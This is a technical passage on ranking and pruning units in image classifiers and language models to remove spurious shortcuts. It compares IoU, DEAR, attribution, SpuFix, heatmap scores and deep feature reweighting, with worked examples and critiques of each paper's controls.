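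Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking. Suppose patches cover 2% of all pixels. Unit A responds strongly to one colour of patch. Its top 0.5% of activations all lie on patches, but none of the next 1.5% do. Unit B responds to patches of every colour and to some other objects, and 60% of its active pixels lie on patches whether the threshold keeps the top 0.5% or the top 2%.

| Share of pixels counted as active | IoU of unit A | IoU of unit B |
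|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5/2.0 = 0.25 | 0.3/2.2 = 0.14 |
| 2% | 0.5/3.5 = 0.14 | 1.2/2.8 = 0.43 |

Bau and colleagues report that their comparisons between networks did not depend on the 0.04 cut-off for counting a unit as a detector, but this cut-off is separate from the active share, the fraction of pixels where a unit counts as active. Moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, not their order. For pruning, it makes sense to match the active share to the artifact's share of the pixels and to check whether the same units stay at the top for nearby values.

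A high threshold also misses units whose activation drops at the artifact. The bare-skin unit from the previous section would have an IoU near zero with the patch, even though it affects the output.

### Shortcuts that have no location

A colour cast affects the whole picture, and so do the traces of file compression. One could give every affected image a mask that covers all of it, as Bau and colleagues did for scenes and textures. Let $N$ be the number of pixels in the affected images, $T$ the number of active pixels in the dataset, and $A$ the number of active pixels that fall in affected images. Then

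$$\text{IoU} = \frac{A}{N + T - A}$$

$N$ is the same for every unit, and the fixed threshold makes $T$ nearly the same, so the ranking depends only on $A$. This ranking only measures whether a unit is more active on images with the shortcut, so it is a form of activation contrast. The mask adds nothing, and a unit that detects the class can again rank highly.

One solution is to apply the shortcut to only part of an image. Tinting or compressing a random rectangle would confine the colour cast or compression to a known region, which would serve as an exact mask. However, a unit that responds to the overall colour of an image might respond only weakly to a tinted rectangle, so this method works best for features that the network detects locally.

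### DEAR: exact masks from inpainted images

*Dissect and Prune* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the traces that image generators leave. Its method, DEAR, modifies classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from real photographs. The paper applies DEAR to two such detectors, Corvi and Rajan, named after their developers. Both are ResNet-50 networks with 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer.

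The detectors had learned a shortcut from their training data, in which some of the real photographs were WEBP-compressed and the generated images were not. They treated compression as a sign that an image was real, so compressing a generated image could make it pass as a photograph.

To locate the units involved, Kim and colleagues took real photographs and replaced a random rectangle in each with content from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Kim and colleagues made 90,000 such images, with rectangles that covered 2% to 20% of the picture, and blurred the edges of the masks so that the seam would not give the rectangle away. They then scored each unit by its *regional activation discrepancy* (RAD):

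$$S_k = \frac{1}{|\Omega_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in \Omega_{\text{in}}} F_k(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Omega_{\text{bg}}|}\sum_{p \in \Omega_{\text{bg}}} F_k(p)$$

$F_k(p)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at grid position $p$, $\Omega_{\text{in}}$ is the set of positions inside the rectangle, and $\Omega_{\text{bg}}$ is the set outside it. A unit whose activation averages 3 inside and 1 outside has a RAD of 2. The scores were averaged over about 6,400 images.

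RAD avoids some of the problems with IoU. It shrinks the mask to the grid instead of enlarging the grid, so coarse cells do not blur the unit's outline, though a very small artifact could vanish from the mask. It needs no threshold, and its sign shows whether a unit responds more strongly to the rectangle or to the rest of the image. But like the raw activation contrast, RAD grows with the scale of a unit's activations.

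DEAR removes the units with the lowest and the highest RAD, an equal fraction $\alpha$ from each end, and tunes $\alpha$ among 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. This removes about 410 of the 2,048 units at 10% and about 1,230 at 30%. DEAR then replaces the head with a new one, trained on the remaining units with both the original training data and the inpainted images, and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

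The table gives averages in per cent over nine image generators. In each cell, the first figure is for the original test images and the second is for the same test after random compression, resizing and colour changes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one, so it does not depend on the detector's classification threshold. Stay-Positive is an earlier method that retrains the head without negative weights, so that no feature can count as evidence that an image is real.

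| Detector | AUC | Real images correct | Generated images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 98.5 / 79.2 | 99.9 / 97.3 | 86.5 / 47.7 |
| Corvi with Stay-Positive | 100.0 / 89.5 | 99.1 / 96.8 | 99.8 / 51.0 |
| Corvi with DEAR | 100.0 / 92.3 | 96.3 / 76.5 | 100.0 / 90.2 |
| Rajan | 96.8 / 92.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 75.0 / 58.2 |
| Rajan with Stay-Positive | 99.6 / 90.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 | 88.2 / 62.3 |
| Rajan with DEAR | 99.9 / 97.1 | 97.4 / 95.1 | 99.2 / 89.5 |

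On processed images, DEAR raised Corvi's accuracy by 42.5 points for generated images but lowered it by 20.8 points for real ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from the detector labeling more images as generated. AUC rose from 79.2% to 92.3%, so the detector also got better at telling the classes apart. The result for Rajan is more convincing because its accuracy on real images fell by less than 5 points.

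The trade-off is clearest on Chameleon, a set of difficult generated images from online art communities. With DEAR, Rajan's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 64.2% on the generated images but fell from 98.9% to 81.7% on real ones. DEAR made Rajan label more images as generated but did not help it separate the two classes, since its AUC fell from 79.9% to 78.9%.

### How much of this comes from choosing the right units?

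DEAR removes units, trains a new head, and adds inpainted images to the training data for that head. Any of these could make the detector less dependent on compression. Let $\Delta a_i$ be the average change in unit $i$'s activation when an image is compressed, $v_i$ the unit's weight in the old head and $v_i'$ its weight in the new one. If $R$ and $R'$ are the output's responses to compression before and after DEAR, and $S$ is the set of pruned units, then

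$$R - R' = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} v_i\,\Delta a_i}_{\text{pruning}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin S} (v_i - v_i')\,\Delta a_i}_{\text{new head}}$$

A ranking should predict the first sum, which is the causal effect $E(S)$ defined earlier. The second sum can be large even if $S$ is a poor choice, and it can be negative if the new head relies more on the compression-sensitive units that remain.

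Measuring the two sums separately would require one experiment that prunes the units but keeps the old head, and another that trains a new head on the same data without pruning. The paper reports neither experiment, and it doesn't compare RAD with IoU, with random units, or with pruning at only one end. DEAR's results therefore don't show whether RAD is a better way to choose units than another ranking.

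The closest comparison for the new head is Stay-Positive, which keeps all the units. On processed images, it raises Corvi's AUC by 10.3 points, compared with 13.1 for DEAR. It lowers Rajan's AUC by 2.3 points, whereas DEAR raises it by 4.2. So a new head can achieve much of the improvement for Corvi, but not every new head helps Rajan. This is not a clean control either, because Stay-Positive forbids negative weights, which is itself a way of excluding units, and does not use the inpainted images.

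Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the inpainted images by training whole detectors from scratch with them. This helped little, and the Rajan version got worse on processed images. They conclude that the gain comes from finding and removing the right units. But training a whole network on inpainted images changes the units themselves, unlike training only a head on them.

They also report similar results when they removed 10%, 20% or 30% from each end. Perhaps the harmful units all lie in the outermost 10% and the next ones are dispensable, or perhaps the new head accounts for most of the result whichever units remain. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would help distinguish these explanations.

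The ranking is at least reproducible. Making the rectangles with two other generators produced rankings whose correlation with the original was between 0.79 and 0.97, and AUC on processed images varied by about 2.5 points for Corvi and 1.0 for Rajan. This suggests that RAD does not just pick up quirks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a reproducible ranking can still select units that don't matter. k-aisi-anti-deepfake's *DEAR Checkpoints* provides public trained weights for both detectors, with and without DEAR, so other researchers could try pruning with the old head in place.

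### Why prune both extremes?

In ISIC, the mask marks the shortcut, and units that overlap with it are candidates for pruning. In DEAR, the mask marks generated content, which the detector is supposed to find. Units with a high RAD therefore look like core-feature units, but DEAR removes them.

Kim and colleagues argue that these units respond to fragile traces specific to one generator, while those at the other end respond to features such as compression in real photographs. As evidence, they plot each unit's RAD against the mean squared change in its activation under WEBP compression. Units at both extremes changed more than those in the middle. However, both quantities depend on scale. If one unit's activations are always ten times another's, its RAD is ten times as far from zero and its squared change is a hundred times as large. A unit that is never active has a RAD of zero and doesn't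 change, so it appears in the middle and counts as robust. Some of the pattern could therefore arise even if fragility had nothing to do with what the units detect. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before computing both quantities would test this.

Kim and colleagues offer a second argument. If the pruned units carried valid evidence that an image was generated, removing them should hurt detection of images from unfamiliar generators, but accuracy on those images rose. The change of head weakens this argument, because a new head that labels more images as generated can raise that accuracy even if useful units were removed.

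Still, their explanation shows a limit of masks. Durable and fragile traces of generation occupy the same rectangle, so a unit's overlap with it cannot show which kind of trace the unit detects. The same could happen with a plaster that covers part of a lesion, where units that detect either one would overlap with the plaster's mask.

Applying DEAR's rule to calibration patches could also do harm. With a patch mask, the units with the highest RAD would be good candidates for pruning, but those with the lowest would be most active on the rest of the image, including the lesion. Pruning them could remove the core features that the repaired classifier needs.

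## How does attribution rank units, and which output should it explain?

Unit attribution estimates how much each unit adds to a chosen output, so it would rank a patch detector near the bottom if the detector's head weight is near zero and the classifier never uses it. Activation contrast and mask overlap can both rank that same detector first. But a unit can add to the benign logit by detecting either the patch or a benign lesion, and an attribution score for that logit does not distinguish the two.

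### Activation times weight, and gradient times activation

In the penultimate layer, the attribution score of unit $i$ is the product $v_i a_i$. This is the unit's contribution to $d$, the benign logit minus the malignant one, so setting the unit to zero lowers $d$ by exactly that amount. One forward pass gives the scores of all units in the layer.

A unit in an earlier layer has no single weight connecting it to the output, so the gradient takes the weight's place. The gradient $\partial d/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which $d$ changes as $a_i$ changes. Extrapolating in a straight line from the current activation down to zero gives

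$$d(a_i = 0) \approx d - a_i\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}$$

so removing the unit should lower $d$ by about $a_i\,\partial d/\partial a_i$. For a convolutional channel, one adds up this product over the grid.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived the gradient-times-activation score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* to find channels they could remove to make a network faster. Measuring each channel's effect exactly requires removing the channels one at a time and recording the change in the loss, the error measure that training minimises. VGG-16, the network they used, has 4,224 channels, so this takes 4,224 runs through the data. Gradient times activation scores all of them with one forward and one backward pass per image, but it is a straight-line approximation of the change in loss and fails where the output has levelled off. A second-order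 version also accounts for curvature, but *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found the two comparable for pruning and continued with the first-order version, which is faster and needs less memory.

The formula needs some changes for removing a shortcut, and one of them is to keep the sign of each unit's score. Molchanov and colleagues took the absolute value because they wanted to retain every unit that mattered. Suppose one unit moves $d$ by 1.5 towards benign on images with a patch, and another moves it by 1.5 towards malignant. Both get the same absolute score, but removing the second would make the classifier lean further towards benign on these images.

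They also explained the loss, and for a shortcut it is better to explain $d$. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to benign on a benign image, the loss is $-\log p$ and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for an image with $p = 0.99$ and 0.4 for one with $p = 0.6$, so an average over images would give the second image forty times the weight of the first. But the patch may be what made the classifier so confident about the first image.

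### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. Let $a$ be the activations of all units in a layer, and scale them together from zero to their actual values:

$$\text{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\; d\alpha$$

In practice, the integral is approximated with $m$ steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the layers above. A layer's scores add up to the difference between $d$ with the actual activations and $d$ with all of them set to zero, a property called *completeness*.

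*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes the version most relevant to pruning, the $\epsilon$-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + \epsilon_j}\,R_j$$

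Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $\epsilon_j$ is a small constant with the same sign as the sum beside it. Suppose unit $j$ has a relevance of 1.2 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below. Without $\epsilon_j$, those units get relevances of 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. This *conservation* of relevance from layer to layer is one reason *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) proposed LRP as a pruning criterion.

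The constant $\epsilon_j$ keeps relevances from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1 and the two units get relevances of 36 and −34.8, which would put both at the extremes of any ranking. An $\epsilon_j$ of 0.5 reduces these to 6 and −5.8. This makes the ranking more stable, but relevance is no longer conserved, because the two values now add up to 0.2 instead of 1.2.

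| Score | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| Activation times weight (penultimate layer only) | 1 forward |
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients with $m$ steps | about $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Ablating $n$ units one at a time | $n + 1$ forward |

All of these scores reduce to $v_i a_i$ in the penultimate layer, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, because the head is linear. The choice among them therefore matters only for earlier layers. Scores there also differ in scale from one layer to the next, so Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the L2 norm of the scores in its layer.

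A ranking can also become outdated during pruning. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* points out that removing some channels changes how relevance reaches the others. Molchanov and colleagues therefore removed one channel at a time, fine-tuned the network and computed the scores again.

### Explaining the class brings in the core features

Looking for patch units by ranking units on their contribution to $d$ in benign images with a patch can go wrong, as the table shows with three invented units. The third is the bare-skin unit from the discussion of activation contrast. Its activation falls when a patch covers the skin.

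| Unit detects | $v_i$ | Activation without patch | Activation with patch | $v_i a_i$ with patch | $v_i$ times the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regular lesion border | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| patch colour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| bare skin | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Plain attribution ranks the lesion-border unit first. This correctly identifies the unit that contributes most to the benign classification, but pruning it would remove a core feature. The bare-skin unit ranks last, although a third of the patch's influence on $d$ passes through it.

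*Contrastive attribution* explains the change in $d$ when the patch is added (the last column). It needs the same image pairs as the paired activation contrast. In the penultimate layer, it multiplies each unit's change in activation by $v_i$, and the average of this product over the pairs is exactly the unit's causal effect $E$ as defined earlier. Without pairs, one can multiply the activation contrast within a single class by $v_i$, but anything that co-occurs with the patch then affects the score again.

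For an earlier layer, let $a$ be the activations without the patch and $a^+$ those with it. Integrated gradients along the path between them gives

$$C_i = (a_i^+ - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}\big(a + \alpha(a^+ - a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores in the layer add up to the change in $d$ for that pair, so their averages add up to $R$, the output's response to the patch.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* applies much the same idea to pairs of corrupted and cleaned images. Edits to different layers of a ResNet-18 had very different effects, so the paper uses the scores to choose which layer to edit, not to rank units for pruning. It states that the scores in every layer add up to the same change in output, which would make layers comparable. This is true of the formula above, but the paper's formula interpolates between the two images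 instead of between their activations, so the scores in a layer can add up to a different value.

For example, suppose a network has one input $x$, one unit with activation $a = \max(0, x - 0.5)$ and output $\max(0, a - 0.25)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises by 0.5 and the output by 0.25. If we interpolate the input, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is 1 only in the last quarter of the path, so the unit's score is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, half the true change. Interpolating the activation gives the correct value, 0.25. It is therefore safer to interpolate activations when ranking units.

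### Restricting the score with a mask or a second dataset

If masks are available but pairs are not, one can count only the relevance that comes from the artifact's pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute this. The method runs LRP's backward pass but lets relevance through only one channel of a chosen layer, which produces a map of the pixels that matter to the output through that channel. Summing the map inside a region gives the channel's relevance there.

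In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, a channel linked to red spots was among the most relevant at the head and the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. With a patch mask as the region, the same calculation would rank channels by how much of the patch's contribution to $d$ passes through them. The lesion-border unit would score low. The bare-skin unit would also score low, because it receives no signal from the patch and responds only to the loss of what the patch covers, though image pairs would detect it.

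Another way to protect core features is to compute attribution on a second dataset and exclude from pruning whatever is important there. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) did this in a language model to suppress sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user believes. The study scored weights on examples of sycophantic responses, where a high score predicts that zeroing the weight will make those responses less likely. It excluded weights that were important on examples of behavior to preserve, then zeroed 1,000 of the rest at once, without recomputing the scores. The study used the scores only to select weights, and tested whether those weights mattered by zeroing them.

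For ISIC, the set to preserve could be images of lesions from both classes without patches. Pruning would then keep the lesion-border unit, because it matters for those images. It would also keep a mixed unit that detects both lesions and patches, so the shortcut would remain in that unit.

All these methods assume that someone already knows what the artifact is and which images contain it. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) tries to identify both by clustering the LRP heatmaps of many images, so that a person can label whole clusters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and when very few images went against the shortcut, as is usual when the shortcut is strong.

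### Letting people label the top-ranked units

An older line of work uses plain attribution to shortlist units and leaves the rest to people. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network had been trained to withstand small deliberate distortions of its input, which tends to make units easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they averaged each unit's activation over the training images that the network assigned to the class, then multiplied the average by the unit's head weight for that class. They kept the five highest-scoring units out of 2,048.

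Crowd workers then looked at the images that activated each unit most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and decided whether the unit responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each unit, which counted as spurious if a majority chose either of the last two. Of the 1,160 class–unit pairs, 160 were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs and 4,370 core ones.

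So about seven of every eight top-ranked units were core. Pruning the top five without the human labels would have removed mostly units the classifier should keep. A unit's label also depended on the class. One unit, which probably detects mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot but core for mountain, valley and volcano. Zeroing its activation would damage the last three classes, whereas zeroing only its head weights for the first three would leave it available to the other classes.

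Singla and Feizi chose this ranking over an earlier one that ranked units by how strongly their activation is associated with the network's errors. A shortcut that gives the right answer on every available image causes no errors, so the earlier ranking would miss it. They used maps of where the units were active to add noise to parts of the images, and did not prune the spurious units. For the class drake, a standard ResNet-50 lost more than 40% of its accuracy when the noise covered any of the spurious features and less than 5% when it covered any of the core ones. This shows that the image regions matter, but it doesn't test the effect of ablating the units.

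### Principal components instead of single units

Averaging attribution over a class can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of its images. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images show a feeder. Suppose a feeder unit contributes 6 to the hummingbird logit in those images and nothing in the others. Its mean contribution is 0.9, so a feather unit that contributes 1.5 in every image ranks above it.

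Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked at variation around the mean instead. They multiplied every penultimate activation by its weight for class $k$, which gives a list of contributions $\psi_k(x)$ for each image $x$. They then ran a principal component analysis on these lists. It finds directions $v_l$, each a weighted combination of units, along which the contributions vary most. (These are vectors, unlike the weight differences $v_i$.) The logit splits into a constant plus one term per component:

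$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \sum_i v_{l,i}\,\big(\psi_{k,i}(x) - m_{k,i}\big)$$

Here $v_{l,i}$ is the entry for unit $i$ in $v_l$, $s_l$ is the sum of these entries, and $m_{k,i}$ is the unit's average contribution over the images of the class. In the example, the feeder unit varies a lot between images and the feather unit does not vary, so the feeder gets its own component.

For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance. Starting from plain grey, they generated an image for each component that maximised its $\alpha_l$, then kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher labelled a component as spurious if the generated image and the strongest training images showed something other than the class object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person had checked the labels, 322 spurious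 components remained, in 233 classes.

The SpuFix repair subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class logit whenever the contribution is positive, which resets above-average contributions to the average. It does not prune units, since a component combines many units and the other classes can still use them all. SpuFix also works on other classifiers, by finding the direction in each that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$.

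The test uses 75 images for each of 100 spurious features, each showing that feature without the class object. AUC here is the probability that the classifier gives the class a higher probability on a real example of that class than on one of these images.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy, before / after SpuFix | Mean AUC, before / after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for labelling | 57.4% / 56.8% | 0.630 / 0.763 |
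| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | 57.9% / 57.2% | 0.651 / 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% / 84.8% | 0.803 / 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% / 87.1% | 0.882 / 0.907 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89.8% / 89.8% | 0.919 / 0.925 |

The first row overstates the method's benefit because Neuhaus and colleagues picked the test images from those with the highest $\alpha_l$ in this same network, and SpuFix removes exactly that quantity. The other rows are a fairer test. The second robust ResNet-50 improves nearly as much as the first, so the choice of images doesn't explain all of the gain. The three stronger classifiers improve by 0.006 to 0.025, perhaps because directions matched to another network's components capture only part of what these classifiers use.

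### Letting accuracy decide which units are harmful

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025) also starts from plain attribution, but uses accuracy instead of human judgement to decide what to remove. Its evidence comes only from language models answering multiple-choice questions. It scores every neuron by applying integrated gradients to the largest logit on ten questions. That logit belongs to the model's top-ranked answer, so this step doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

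Next they search for the best layer and pruning rate. They remove the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the neurons in one layer, measuring accuracy each time, and repeat this for every layer. (Their pseudocode goes up to 50%.) For a 32-layer model this makes 256 settings. Measuring accuracy does require correct answers. The paper mentions a held-out validation set in one place, but says elsewhere that both steps use the same ten questions.

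On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 75.19% to 82.35%. Across five random draws of the ten questions, it averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. This is surprisingly steady, given that accuracy on ten questions can take only eleven values and many of the 256 settings must tie. Accuracy was even higher, at 85.25%, when the search used ten questions that the model already answered correctly. Accuracy on such a set starts at 100%, so the search could only rule out settings that broke an answer.

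Removing random neurons left accuracy at 75.19%, which would suggest that the ranking matters if the random runs removed as many neurons as the ranked ones. They may have removed fewer. BoolQ has about 3,270 test questions, and the best pruning rate for it was 35% of a layer. Removing that many random neurons without changing the accuracy to two decimal places would be surprising. A fair control would remove equally many neurons and use the same search over 256 settings.

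The formula for the score scales one neuron's weights from zero to their full value while the rest of the model stays fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is exactly the drop in the largest logit when that neuron is removed, so ablating the neuron would give the same number with less computation. But the paper reports scoring all 458,752 neurons in about 4.7 seconds per question, which is far too fast to compute a separate path for each neuron. The code presumably scales many neurons together, in which case the scores are not exact ablation effects.

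This method uses attribution to find the neurons that matter most to the answers, and accuracy to choose the layer where removing them helps. It doesn't check whether the neurons carry a shortcut. A model that outputs "yes" too often would also become more accurate if pruning made it output "no" more often. Supporting the claim about shortcuts would require measuring the model's response to a specific cue before and after pruning.

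### Editing a single connection

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization with Single-Weight Fictitious Class Unlearning*, change one head weight per class in image classifiers. They treat the shortcut as a class of its own. For Waterbirds, they copy the classifier, freeze everything except the head, and train a new head to predict the background. They then score each weight in that head by multiplying three things: the total activation it receives on images with the shortcut, the total size of its loss gradient on those images, and a ratio of entropies. The ratio favours weights whose activation comes from few classes while their gradients come from many. In a test on handwritten digits, the full score removed the intended digits more cleanly than activation and gradient alone.

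The top-ranked weight marks a connection, and they edit the corresponding weight $w_j$ in the original head. If $w$ is the list of all head weights for the class, the new value is

$$w_j' = -\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

which turns the class's decision surface at right angles to where it was. Since this is drastic, they mix old and new, using $r w_j' + (1-r)w_j$ with $r$ between 0 and 1. They choose the $r$ that gives the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, about 13% for Waterbirds.

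Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The method used attribution to choose the connection, shortcut labels to define the target, and worst-group accuracy to set the strength of the edit. The paper lists the method as needing no group labels, but training the new head requires labels for the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy can't be computed without knowing the groups.

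This edit can reverse a unit's contribution, whereas pruning only removes it. Suppose $w_j$ is 0.5 and the other 2,047 weights are 0.05 each. Then $\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2$ is about 5.12, so $w_j'$ is about −12.2. With $r$ at 13%, the edited weight is −1.16. When the shortcut appears, the unit now subtracts more than twice as much from the class logit as it used to add. If its activation rises by 0.4 with the shortcut, its contribution to the response changes from +0.2 to −0.46, which cancels 0.46 of what other units contribute. One weight can therefore offset a shortcut that is spread over many units, as long as its unit responds to the shortcut reliably. Setting the weight to zero instead would show how much of the shortcut that unit had carried.

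## Does it help to ask which pixels drive each unit?

Attribution can also run from a unit back to the pixels, which gives a *unit heatmap* showing where in the image the unit's activation comes from. If most of the heat lies on the calibration patch, the unit probably detects patches. Measuring the share of heat on the patch combines attribution with a mask of the shortcut. Because this attribution explains the unit's activation rather than a class logit, it doesn't show whether the head uses the unit.

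### Grad-CAM for a single unit

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a popular way to make heatmaps for convolutional networks. Let $A^k$ be the activation grid of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer, $Z$ the number of grid positions, and $y$ the output to explain. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds up the grids and sets negative values to zero:

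$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Enlarging $L$ to the size of the image gives the heatmap. The output $y$ is usually a class logit, but it can be any differentiable activation, including the activation of a single unit.

In a ResNet, penultimate unit $i$ is the average of its own activation grid, $a_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^i_p$. Its gradient is $1/Z$ at every position of that grid and zero for all other channels, so the heatmap is $L = A^i/Z$, a rescaled copy of the grid. The gradient therefore adds no information for these units, and the combined method is a form of mask overlap.

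Average-pooled units avoid one known failure of Grad-CAM. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network whose output could not depend on the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the predicted class still had about 22% as much heat in those rows as in the whole image, measured by the L2 norm. This happens because Grad-CAM applies $\alpha_k$ to a unit's whole grid, even where later layers ignore part of it. With average pooling, every position counts equally, so a single weight is correct. The heatmap can still be misleading about pixels, because the activation at one grid position may depend on pixels well outside the corresponding cell.

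### The neuron spurious score

Le and colleagues turned unit heatmaps into a ranking with their *neuron spurious score*:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_p b_{ij}(p)\, m_j(p)}{\sum_p b_{ij}(p)}$$

Here $b_{ij}(p)$ is 1 where unit $i$'s heatmap for image $j$ exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $m_j(p)$ is 1 inside the mask of the shortcut. If a unit's heatmap marks 300 pixels and 200 of them lie on the patch, that image contributes 0.67. Unlike IoU, the score doesn't fall when the heatmap doesn't cover the whole patch, so a large shortcut doesn't limit it. A small shortcut does limit the score, because even a single active grid cell can be larger than the patch. If that cell is 32 × 32 pixels and we ignore smoothing, a patch inside it must cover at least 717 pixels for the unit to reach 0.7.

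Le and colleagues computed the score over 50 random training images. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, it ranged from 0 to 0.8. An image without a patch contributes zero, so a score of 0.8 requires at least 40 of the 50 images to have one. Only 41% of the training images have patches, so the sample must have come mainly from those images. That makes the score vulnerable to the problem with border units described earlier.

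They called scores above 0.7 high and those below 0.2 low. In the example heatmaps, units with high or low scores consistently focused on the patch or the lesion, while those in between switched from image to image. But a unit that detects only patches can also get an intermediate score. A unit scores zero on images where it is inactive, so one that responds only to green patches scores 0.3 overall if 30% of the images have a green patch.

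### Pruning the high-scoring units

Le and colleagues set the head weights of all units above 0.7 to zero, with and without fine-tuning the head on group-balanced data. The table shows each group's accuracy in per cent.

| ResNet-18 on ISIC | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 |
| Units pruned | 90 | 100 | 59 | 40 |
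| Head fine-tuned | 81 | 99 | 75 | 51 |
| Units pruned, head fine-tuned | 81 | 99 | 77 | 56 |

Pruning alone barely changed the gap between malignant images with and without a patch. With a fine-tuned head (last two rows), however, pruning raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points, or about 41 of the 821 images, and narrowed the gap from 24 points to 21 without reducing accuracy on benign images. There is no matched random control, so some of the improvement might come from using fewer units.

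Another experiment in the same paper suggests that pruning can remove much more of the patch's influence. The researchers froze the network's weights and learned which ones to keep, using a training set from which they had removed every image with a patch, all of them benign. The resulting subnetwork correctly classified 93% of benign images with or without a patch, 49% of malignant images without one and 45% with one. (These figures come from the paper's chart; its text gives 99% for benign images.) The gap in accuracy between malignant images with and without a patch shrank from 20 points to 4.

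Average accuracy over the two malignant groups stayed at 47%, so this was not a general shift towards calling lesions malignant. The worst group gained only 8 points and malignant images without patches lost 8, which suggests that some of the removed weights also carried information about malignant lesions. Still, the network could lose most of its dependence on the patch, and pruning the units with the highest heatmap scores removed little of that dependence.

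### Deep feature reweighting

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) is the head-retraining method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It discards the head and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small group-balanced set, leaving the rest of the network frozen. With classes coded as $y_j = \pm 1$, the new weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_j(b+\sum_i w_i a_i(x_j))}\big) + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

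The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so DFR also prunes units, though no one chooses them by what they detect. In the original experiments, DFR raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%.

Pruning works because the network has usually learned the core features already. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds reached 38.4% accuracy on its worst group, but 94% when the test birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

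Le and colleagues applied DFR to their ResNet-18 and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and compared the units' average spurious score before and after.

| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before / after | Head weights set to zero | Average score, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% / 71% | 80% | 0.40 / 0.39 |
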